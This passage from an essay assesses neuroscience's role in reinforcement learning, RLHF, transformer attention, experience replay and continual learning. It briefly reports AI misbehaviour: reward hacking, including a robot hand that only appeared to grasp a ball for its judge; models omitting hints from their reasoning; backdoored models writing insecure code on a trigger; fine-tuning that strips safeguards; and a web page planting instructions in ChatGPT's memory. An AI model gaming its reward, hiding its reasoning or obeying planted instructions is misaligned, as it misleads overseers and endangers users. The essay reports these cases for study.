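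Barto's student Robert Crites applied the approach outside games, training a controller for four elevators in a ten-storey building on 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days on a workstation. In simulation, the controller beat the best hand-designed rules he and Barto knew of.

Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, also used a TD error. So did AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also relied on value estimates, but its value network learned from the final results of games.

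It is hard to find an engineer who kept working on TD learning because of the dopamine finding in monkeys. The 2015 paper on deep Q-networks mentions the parallel in its abstract, so the finding was at least a good way to present the approach, but by then TD learning already had a long record of working.

Researchers then used value estimates to train language models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which one network writes a response and a second, the critic, predicts how much reward the response will earn. TD errors calculated from these predictions help identify which words made the response better or worse.

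Some newer methods do without the critic. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, and many developers of open models have adopted it or something similar. The leading American companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much they still rely on critics.

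The new method still compares a reward with an expectation, as Rescorla and Wagner did, but it drops the comparison between successive predictions that TD learning added. Unlike a rat, which can't relive the same moment, a language model can answer the same question eight times from the same starting point, so averaging the rewards is an easy way to estimate what to expect.

### Reward hacking

TD learning improves an agent's predictions of reward, but δ contains no information about whether the reward measures what people want. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used a TD method to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalize moving away. The program learned to exploit this flaw in the specification, a behavior called reward hacking, by riding in circles near the start and collecting the reward on each lap.

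Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a remedy for this case a year later. Their method adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ(s) is any score for a state, such as closeness to the goal. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any closed loop cancel out, so the agent gains nothing from riding in circles. They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best. The bonus has the same form as the change in prediction in a TD error, but they needed only Bellman's mathematics for the proof.

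Reward hacking isn't specific to TD learning, since any strong search for high reward can find such loopholes. Better learning methods made it a practical problem, much as better image recognition made adversarial examples one. The brain must face a version of reward hacking too. How it computes its rewards is a separate question, which the dopamine recordings did not answer.

### Learning from human feedback

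People can often recognize good behaviour even if they can't write down a reward for it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this to train agents. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a network, the reward model, to give every clip a score R such that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

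If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The agent then learned to earn high scores through reinforcement learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, made in under an hour. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF was meant as safety work, because it lets people specify goals they can't program. It doesn't eliminate reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person judging it to be grasping the ball.

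RLHF also made language models much easier to use. ChatGPT, which was trained with it, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch in November 2022. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* against the criticism that it had mainly sped up AI. When he started, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in fixing its deeper problems, such as how to judge work that people can't evaluate. He wanted to get a basic version running so that research on those problems could begin.

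On capabilities, Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. He attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to the free chat window and to how little the public knew about what models could already do. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

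Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. After some argument about what counts as investment, their views turned out to be closer than they had seemed. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the part due to RLHF must be smaller.

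There is little evidence on that part. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, nicknamed Sydney, which apparently had no RLHF and insulted and threatened some of its users. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

*What just happened?*, a later post by a former OpenAI employee, cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The post treats this as a comparison between RLHF and supervised training. But the larger model was the original GPT-3, which had neither, so the result shows their combined effect. When OpenAI compared the two methods in models of equal size, people still preferred RLHF, but by a smaller margin.

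Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught on. *What just happened?* objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up one input to AI after another, each time assuming that something else would slow progress later. If they speed up every input, nothing will be left to slow progress. The objection seems right as a warning about this habit, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about RLHF.

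In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users easily provoked into saying terrible things. He admires Christiano's essay but thinks it only partly confronts this problem. Nielsen says he is torn, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop this work, because progress on safety is easier with real systems to test.

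If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team brought its commercial benefits forward only a little, but it also gave safety research only a short head start. Christiano replied that the head start was still worth having because people could begin on the next problem sooner. But he conceded that much of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods such as having AI systems debate each other to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Part of the head start was therefore wasted, while the product became popular faster than almost anyone had expected. This makes it doubtful that RLHF brought protection forward more than capability, even by a few weeks.

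Neuroscience deserves very little of the credit or blame for this. The formula for preferences comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. The critic comes from TD learning, but in 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train a language model directly on people's choices without a critic or any reinforcement learning.

### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** No. Experiments on animal behaviour and a speculation about neurons helped shape TD learning. The dopamine evidence came later.
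2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** Perhaps five years later without the psychology of animal learning. Without recordings from brains, it would have come at the same time.
3. **What capability followed?** Programs that learned to play games at expert level, and a way to train language models that some developers have since replaced.
4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** Research on reward hacking and RLHF, which also helped to sell AI products. Neither needed a finding about the brain.

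## Attention in brains and in transformers

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation is called attention. AI researchers have used that word for two quite different things, and the kind of attention in transformers owes less to research on brains than the other kind does. The name still makes attention look like neuroscience's biggest contribution to AI, because psychologists have used it since the nineteenth century for a mental faculty they study.

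### Attention in people and animals

William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is. More than a century later, a group of psychologists and neuroscientists titled an article "No one knows what attention is". *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

Eye movements are the visible form of attention. People see fine detail only with the centre of the retina, so they shift their gaze several times a second, and where they look depends partly on what they want to find out. People can also attend to something without moving their eyes. In a typical experiment, a person stares at the middle of a screen while a cue marks a spot off to one side. If a striped pattern then flashes at that spot, the person judges the angle of the stripes more accurately than if it flashes somewhere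 else.

When researchers record from monkeys during such tasks, a cell in the visual system typically fires 20–30% more if the cue points to its receptive field. A cell that would have fired 40 times a second fires about 50 times, even though the image is the same. This resembles turning up the gain on an amplifier. Attending to a feature such as the colour blue has a similar effect on cells that prefer blue, wherever their receptive fields lie.

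### The operation in a transformer

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector. The initial vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans, so the network has to mix in information from the surrounding words. From each word's vector it computes three new ones, a query q, a key k and a value v, using weights learned in training. It then updates word i in three steps:

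- Score every word j: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
- Turn the scores into weights with a function called softmax: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)
- Take the weighted average of the values: oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The product q · k is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and d is the number of entries in a key. If the entries are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance d, so dividing by √d keeps the scores similar in size for keys of any length. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

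Suppose the network is updating "bank" in the phrase "steep river bank". Let d be 4 and let the query for "bank" be (1, 1, 1, 1). In this toy example, the first entry of each value stands for landscape and the second for money.

| Word | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steep | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
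| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weighted average is (0.88, 0.12), so "bank" has moved from an even split to a meaning mostly about landscape. In a real network, training sets all these numbers, and the entries rarely have such neat meanings. Each layer also runs several copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, each with different weights.

A transformer computes a score for every pair of words, which makes a million scores per head for a text of 1,000 words. This is a large part of its computation, whereas attention in the brain saves work by leaving most of the input half-processed. Lindsay also points out that no obvious signal from the current task directs a transformer's attention. She suggests that the closest analogue in psychology may be priming, in which people recognize "doctor" faster if they have just read "hospital".

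### Networks that take glimpses

Some AI researchers did set out to imitate the eye. In *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*, Larochelle and Hinton (2010) gave a network a simulated retina. In one experiment, the retina had 38 sharp pixels in the middle and 60 coarse regions around them. The network had to learn where to look and how to combine what it saw with where it had seen it. They argued that if a visual system with billions of neurons limits its processing this way, there is even more reason to do so in a model with a few thousand units.

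In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) also drew inspiration from studies of human eye movements. Their model took up to eight glimpses of an image, using the earlier ones to choose each new location. Backpropagation needs a gradient, and an all-or-nothing jump to a single location doesn't provide one, so they trained this choice with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

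They tested the model on handwritten digits surrounded by fragments of other digits. In images of 60 by 60 pixels, it misread 5.23% of the digits, compared with 7.83% for a convolutional network with about as many parameters. In images of 100 by 100 pixels, the error rates were 10.83% and 16.51%, and the model needed no more computation than it did for the smaller images. The convolutional network had only one convolutional layer, so the results don't show how the model would compare with a deeper network such as AlexNet.

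Research on human vision preceded the design and shaped it. But the approach never became standard, and the vision transformers that now dominate process every patch of the image.

### From translation to the transformer

The transformer came out of machine translation. In early 2014, a typical translation network had an encoder that compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder that wrote the translation from that vector. Long sentences didn't fit well into one vector, so their translations were worse. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for each source word instead. Before writing each new word, their decoder scored all these vectors, used softmax to turn the scores into weights, and took the weighted average of the vectors. A small network computed the scores, whereas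 a transformer uses q · k. Since the weights change smoothly, backpropagation could train the whole system.

This raised the BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

Both the encoder and the decoder were still recurrent networks, which work through a sentence one word at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and built the transformer around attention. They wanted to reduce computation, process all the words of a sentence in parallel, and shorten the path between distant words. In a recurrent network, information from the first of 50 words passes through 49 steps to reach the last, while attention connects them in one. Their larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after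 three and a half days of training on eight graphics cards.

Neither team cited brain research or the glimpse models. The transformer did use dropout, one other method from the advocates' list. Without it, the smaller model's score on a development test fell from 25.8 to 24.6.

### Bahdanau's account

Dzmitry Bahdanau came to Yoshua Bengio's lab in Montreal as an intern. About eight years after the invention of the attention mechanism, he described it in an email to Karpathy, who published the email in December 2024. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, from the same month, reports the email and adds a statement from Bengio.

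Bahdanau first planned to have two cursors move through the source sentence and the translation, an idea based on an earlier model by Alex Graves. This plan was too complex to finish during the internship, so he made the cursors move in step, which worked but seemed inelegant. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He said this was "sort of inspired" by translation exercises in his middle-school English lessons, where a pupil's gaze goes back and forth between the two texts. He named the model RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the final drafts. Bahdanau says that earlier cognitive-science papers did not influence the idea, and that it was bound to appear once graphics cards were fast enough.

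People's memories of their own originality deserve some suspicion, and Bahdanau got at least one detail wrong. He remembered Bengio adding "attention" to the conclusion, but in the published paper the word appears in the description of the decoder. The paper supports the rest of his story fairly well. Bahdanau and colleagues mostly described their method as a search, used "attention" in only one passage, and named a 2013 handwriting-generation network by Graves as the most similar earlier work. That network also learned which part of a text to use at each moment, but it could only move forward through the text.

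Bahdanau can speak only for himself, though. Bengio told Turing Post that the lab knew about the glimpse models, since Hugo Larochelle had been his doctoral student, and that there was plenty of older work in cognitive science and neuroscience. But he said his own insight became strong when he thought about how people translate, since nobody would read a whole French book and then write the English version from memory.

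Others give brain research more credit. Hassabis and colleagues present the translation model as an example of attention directed inward, at the contents of memory, and write that this idea from neuroscience inspired work in AI, but they cite no statement from the model's designers. Zador and colleagues, who include Bengio, claim only the loose inspiration mentioned earlier. Their claim is compatible with both recollections if brain research was in the background and supplied the name. The school exercise was an observation about human attention that didn't require laboratory research. Without neuroscience, the same model would probably have appeared at about the same time under the name RNNSearch.

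In October 2014, about a month after the translation paper, Graves and colleagues at DeepMind released the Neural Turing Machine, which also used a softmax-weighted average, in this case to read from a memory store. They discussed psychologists' research on working memory, so their work owed more to the study of minds, but it did not produce the operation any sooner.

There was a much older route as well. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that build a temporary table of weights as they read. In today's terms the table is W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ, and applying it to a query gives

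Wq = Σⱼ (kⱼ · q)vⱼ

which is attention without the softmax. Few people used the idea for more than twenty years. This suggests that Bahdanau was right about the graphics cards, and that the field had been short of computing power and data more than of facts about the brain.

### Resemblances found later

Since then, researchers have found several similarities between transformers and models of memory in the brain. John Hopfield's 1982 network can recover a whole stored pattern from part of it, an ability called associative memory. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues devised a version for continuous numbers and showed that one step of its recall is the same calculation as transformer attention. In 2021 James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens connected transformers with models of the hippocampus. When they had a transformer learn its representation of position from a series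 of movements, some of its units became active in patterns like those of grid cells and place cells, which track where an animal is.

Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that attention and other innovations "mirror neurobiological processes". But a likeness noticed in 2020 cannot have guided a design from 2014, and neither team cited Hopfield's older network. To get these matches, Ramsauer and colleagues also had to change Hopfield's network, and Whittington and colleagues had to change how the transformer handles position.

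Attention also resembles a method from statistics. In 1964 Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed predicting a quantity by averaging known cases, with more weight on the closer ones. Their formula becomes the attention formula if closeness is measured in a suitable way. This resemblance is at least as exact as the one with the hippocampus, and it is equally poor evidence of where transformers came from.

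### What rests on attention

Attention has done more for capabilities than any other method covered so far. Because transformers process all the words of a training text in parallel, developers could spread training over many more chips and use far more text. GPT-3 (2020) had roughly 800 times as many parameters as the largest model that Vaswani and colleagues trained. Transformers can now hold conversations and write software, and attention is also central to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Because so many capabilities depend on attention, neuroscience would have made a large contribution if it had sped up the method's development by even a month, but there is little evidence that it did.

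Attention seemed relevant to safety because it offered a way to see what a model was doing. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the attention weights, which showed their network matching the French "zone" with "Area" as it reordered "European Economic Area". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a "side benefit", and showed attention heads that apparently connected "its" with the noun it referred to.

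These pictures can mislead, because a weight shows how much of a value enters the average but not what the value contains. If the value for "river" in the example were (0, 0), "river" would still have the largest weight but would contribute nothing. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could often swap a text classifier's attention weights for very different ones and get nearly the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitutes separately for each input, and showed that the weights a model learns in training carry useful information. So the weights alone are weak evidence of how a model behaves, and later researchers who traced circuits through transformers also examined what each head does with the information it collects.

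A newer source of evidence is the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, which developers can search for signs that a model plans to cheat. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text informative on hard problems. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues called monitoring this reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity for safety. Models can leave out what influenced them. When Anthropic put hints in test questions that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about 25% of the time. The reasoning is readable because the models learned from human writing, and checking it doesn't require neuroscience.

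### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** For the glimpse models, yes. For the transformer, probably not, although research on attention supplied the name.
2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** The glimpse models might have come years later. The transformer would have come at about the same time.
3. **What capability followed?** Large language models, along with much of modern image processing and protein prediction. The glimpse models contributed little to any of these.
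4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** Researchers inspected attention weights, with disputed results, and began to monitor written reasoning. Neither needed a finding about the brain.

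## Experience replay and protected memories

A graduate student working on robots published experience replay two years before the best-known recordings of replay in rats, although the DeepMind researchers who later made the method famous called it "biologically inspired" in their paper. That description makes it look like a better case for neuroscience than attention, which took its name from psychology and perhaps little else.

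### Replay in sleeping rats

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time in each of three rats. Two rats searched a box for scattered food, the third ran along a track with four arms, and all three slept before and afterwards. A place cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot, so two place cells with overlapping spots fire together as the rat runs. These pairs also fired together more often during sleep after the run than during sleep before it, while pairs with separate spots showed no such increase. The effect faded within each sleep session, with a time constant of about 12 minutes.

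These results concern pairs of cells firing within a tenth of a second of each other, so they don't show that the cells repeated a whole route in order, though later recordings did. Wilson and McNaughton also didn't test whether the rats needed this activity to remember. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which much of the replay happens, and their rats learned a maze more slowly.

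### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed a reason for replay. They began with evidence that people who lose the hippocampus often forget the months or years before the injury but keep older memories. In several experiments, rats and monkeys remembered something better if more time had passed between learning it and losing the hippocampus. If memories only faded, the extra time could not have helped, so the brain must gradually build a second copy elsewhere.

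They propose that the hippocampus stores a new experience immediately and then reactivates it many times. Each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neocortex has to learn slowly and from a mixture of experiences, because learning one new thing quickly would overwrite what it already holds.

McClelland and colleagues took this last point from artificial networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network one set of sums and then another, and found that it quickly lost the ability to do the first set, a failure now called catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues showed the same thing with a network already trained on some facts about birds and fish. When they then trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, its knowledge of other animals got worse, but when they mixed the penguin with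 the old examples, it learned more slowly and kept what it had learned before. The failures of artificial networks thus helped explain the brain, when AI had taken nothing from this theory.

### What Lin drew on

Long-Ji Lin wanted to make reinforcement learning fast enough for robots. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) pointed out that the usual algorithms used each experience once and then threw it away. This was wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the robot, are costly. Lin instead stored experiences and presented them to the learning algorithm again.

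Lin tested this in a simulated 25-by-25 grid, where an agent looked for 15 pieces of food while four enemies chased it. Agents with replay learned much faster, although in one of the two studies the agents without it had roughly caught up after 300 games. Lin's agents replayed events in reverse order, so that credit for a meal spread quickly to the moves that led to it. Fourteen years later, David Foster and Matthew Wilson found that a rat's place cells also replay a run in reverse just after it ends.

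Lin cited no research on the hippocampus or on sleep, although Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had reported in 1989 that hippocampal cells active in a waking rat fire more in later sleep. Lin compared replay with planning. In Sutton's Dyna architecture, an agent learns a model of its world and practises on imagined steps, and Lin argued that a store of past experiences already serves as such a model. Hassabis and colleagues trace Dyna to a 1943 theory of mental models by the psychologist Kenneth Craik. If neuroscience is defined broadly enough to include psychology, it made a distant contribution to experience replay.

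Lin's subsequent thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), added a second reason to use replay. A network forgets what it learned about places the agent hasn't visited for a while, and replay refreshes that knowledge. McClelland and colleagues made much the same argument about the brain two years later.

Hassabis and colleagues nevertheless write that experience replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact, and they describe the 1995 theory. That theory can't have inspired Lin's earlier invention, but it could have inspired DeepMind's decision to revive it.

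### The deep Q-network

In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, described an agent that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. Its convolutional network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Training repeats three steps:

1. Store. After each action, save the state, the action, the reward and the next state (s, a, r, s′) in a memory that holds the latest million entries.
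2. Sample. Pick 32 entries at random.
3. Update. For each entry, compute the target y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q⁻(s′, a′), and move the weights to reduce (y − Q(s, a))².

Q⁻ is the target network, an older copy of the network that the program refreshes only every 10,000 updates. Without it, each update would also shift the target, and the estimates could push each other upwards. Since the agent updates after every fourth action, it uses each experience about 32 / 4 = 8 times before discarding it.

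Random sampling also breaks the correlation between successive examples. If n examples each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For 32 unrelated examples this is 0.03σ². For 32 successive frames with a correlation of, say, 0.9, it is 0.90σ², so the batch is hardly more informative than a single frame. Training on successive frames also creates a feedback loop. If the agent currently tends to move left, it sees mostly the left side of the screen, trains on that, and may get stuck there.

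The agent beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It needed about 38 days' worth of play per game, while the tester had about two hours of practice. In shorter training runs, Mnih and colleagues switched replay and the target network on and off, with these scores:

| Version | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and target network | 316.8 | 2,894.4 |
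| Replay only | 240.7 | 822.6 |
| Target network only | 10.2 | 1,003.0 |
| Neither | 3.2 | 275.8 |

The agent was almost useless at Breakout without replay. In Seaquest, however, removing the target network, which no one attributes to neuroscience, hurt performance slightly more than removing replay did.

The paper's history weakens the case for the hippocampus as the source of replay. DeepMind released a first version of the agent in December 2013. That version already used replay, cited Lin for it, and did not mention the hippocampus. The 2015 paper added the passages on the brain. Its new authors included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus. Its statement of contributions lists Hassabis among those who conceived the work, but credits Kumaran only with helping to write the paper. Martin Riedmiller, who worked on both versions, had been training networks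 on stored experience since 2005.

DeepMind's engineers had a working precedent and a practical need for replay in 2013, though Hassabis, who ran the company, may well have also liked it because of his earlier research. In 2016, Mnih and other DeepMind researchers broke the correlations without replay by running many copies of the agent in parallel, and got better results in half the training time.

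### DeepMind as a test case

Perhaps neuroscience mattered more through its role in the founding of DeepMind than through any method it inspired. Hassabis, a former games programmer, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he showed that patients with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine new scenes. He also met Shane Legg there, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman on the premise that brain research could guide work toward general AI.

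Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, weeks after the first Atari paper, for a reported £400 million. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented the later version of the Atari agent as the first general-purpose agent of its kind, and suggested that users might one day ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The purchase alarmed competitors. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. They launched OpenAI that December.

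DeepMind also did early safety research. In 2011 Legg had called AI his top risk for the century, and he co-wrote the 2015 Atari paper and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied how to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruption by its operators. They proved that the simple form of Q-learning already meets their condition for this, because it learns the value of the best actions even while somebody forces it to take others. Replay relies on the same feature, since it trains the agent on actions it would no longer choose.

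It's hard to credit neuroscience with much of this, for either capabilities or safety. Hassabis studied the brain partly because he already wanted to build AI, so he might have founded a similar company without the doctorate. Legg's doctorate was on a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, and his worries about AI didn't come from brain research. But if the premise helped bring the founders and their investors together, it probably did more for capabilities. No safety result from DeepMind's first years had an effect comparable to the race the company helped start.

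### Protecting the weights

Replay preserves old knowledge by rehearsing it, which requires storing the old data. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, considered this impractical when there are many tasks, because the amount of stored data must grow with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, protects the network's weights.

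They started from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow, and they stay enlarged while it learns other things. When researchers selectively shrank these synapses, the mouse lost the skill. To get a similar effect, Kirkpatrick and colleagues first train a network on task A, which leaves its weights at θ*. They then train it on task B by minimizing

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

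L_B is the loss on task B, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's performance on task A is to weight i. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

A toy network has two weights, both at 0 after task A, with F₁ = 1, F₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1. Task B requires the weights to add up to 3, and its loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)².

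| Training on task B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Added loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Equal springs (F = 1 for both) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The equal springs do worse on both tasks, because they also hold back the weight that could have moved cheaply.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way. Earlier methods had managed two such tasks in a row, while theirs learned a longer series with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained one agent on ten Atari games in turn, counting each game as 1 if the agent reached human level. The agent's total stayed below 1 until they added the penalty, which let it learn several games. It still scored lower than ten separate networks, and it also needed a replay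 memory for each game.

The mouse experiments came first and motivated the method, so this is a better case of inspiration than replay. But statistics leads to the same formula. By Bayes' rule,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

so whatever the network learned from A serves as the starting assumption for B. If p(θ | A) is roughly a bell curve around θ*, its logarithm is the spring penalty with a minus sign. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give this derivation themselves and take the bell-curve approximation from work by David MacKay in 1992. The mice suggested that some connections should resist change, but the rule for choosing them came from statistics.

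### Later methods

Elastic weight consolidation works in the setting it was designed for. In a 2025 replication that reuses the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. But *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review that covers the method's basis in neuroscience, described its wider usefulness as unresolved.

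In 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias taught networks the ten digits two at a time. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation got almost 99% of test digits right when given the pair each digit came from. On the harder test of choosing among all ten digits, they got 20%, no better than ordinary training, while networks that rehearsed stored or generated examples got over 90%. Elastic weight consolidation can preserve the weights learned for each pair, but it can't teach a network to distinguish a 2 from a 7 if the network never sees them together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had considered rehearsal impractical, but it has worked better than their method.

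Continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old skills, is still a weakness of large models. Etter wrote in November 2025 that standard deep learning has difficulty accumulating knowledge incrementally, and new companies have made solving this their main promise. The usual way to give a chatbot memory is to save notes and add them to later prompts, which avoids the problem because the weights stay fixed.

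Researchers cite the brain as inspiration for several recent systems. HippoRAG (2024) and its 2025 successor link facts from many documents in a searchable network, following a theory that the hippocampus stores an index to memories kept in the neocortex. Google's Titans has a memory module that changes its own weights as it processes text, and changes them more when the text is surprising. In late 2025, some of the Titans researchers introduced Nested Learning, in which parts of a network update at different speeds. They compared today's language models to patients who can't form new long-term memories.

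Other projects have reduced forgetting without borrowing from neuroscience. In 2025 a team at Meta taught a language model new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, but by only 11% when the team updated just the few memory slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reduced forgetting by using a model that could see worked examples to teach a copy of itself that couldn't. It isn't clear that the brain-inspired projects work better, and the "surprise" in Titans is the size of the gradient, which ordinary training already computes.

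### Does stable memory make AI safer?

Protection against forgetting could keep later training from erasing good behaviour that a model has already learned. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, and even harmless data weakened them somewhat. The same year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a simple form of rehearsal, mixing a few hundred safety examples into a model's training data, made the model much safer.

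Protecting particular weights has worked less well. In 2024 Boyi Wei and colleagues located the roughly 3% of a model's weights that mattered most for refusing harmful requests. Even when they froze those weights, further training could still remove the refusals, presumably because changes to the other weights bypassed the frozen ones. Elastic weight consolidation has had one direct use in safety. In 2023 Alvin Heng and Harold Soh used it, together with replay, to make image generators forget chosen content, such as nudity, while keeping their other abilities.

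Protecting what a model has learned also preserves its faults. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when a prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A method that made values harder to change would make such a model harder to correct, so it would help only if the values were already right when it was applied.

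Systems that keep learning in use are a bigger worry, because a safety test covers only the model as it was on the day of the test. If a million copies each learn from a different user, they soon become a million different models that nobody has tested. Attackers can also teach these systems. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's saved notes and make it leak later conversations. People can read and delete those notes, which they can't do with changes spread over billions of weights.

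Medical regulators have begun to deal with this. Under guidance from late 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers update an AI device without a new application if they specified the changes and the tests in advance. This rule suits planned updates better than a system that learns every day.

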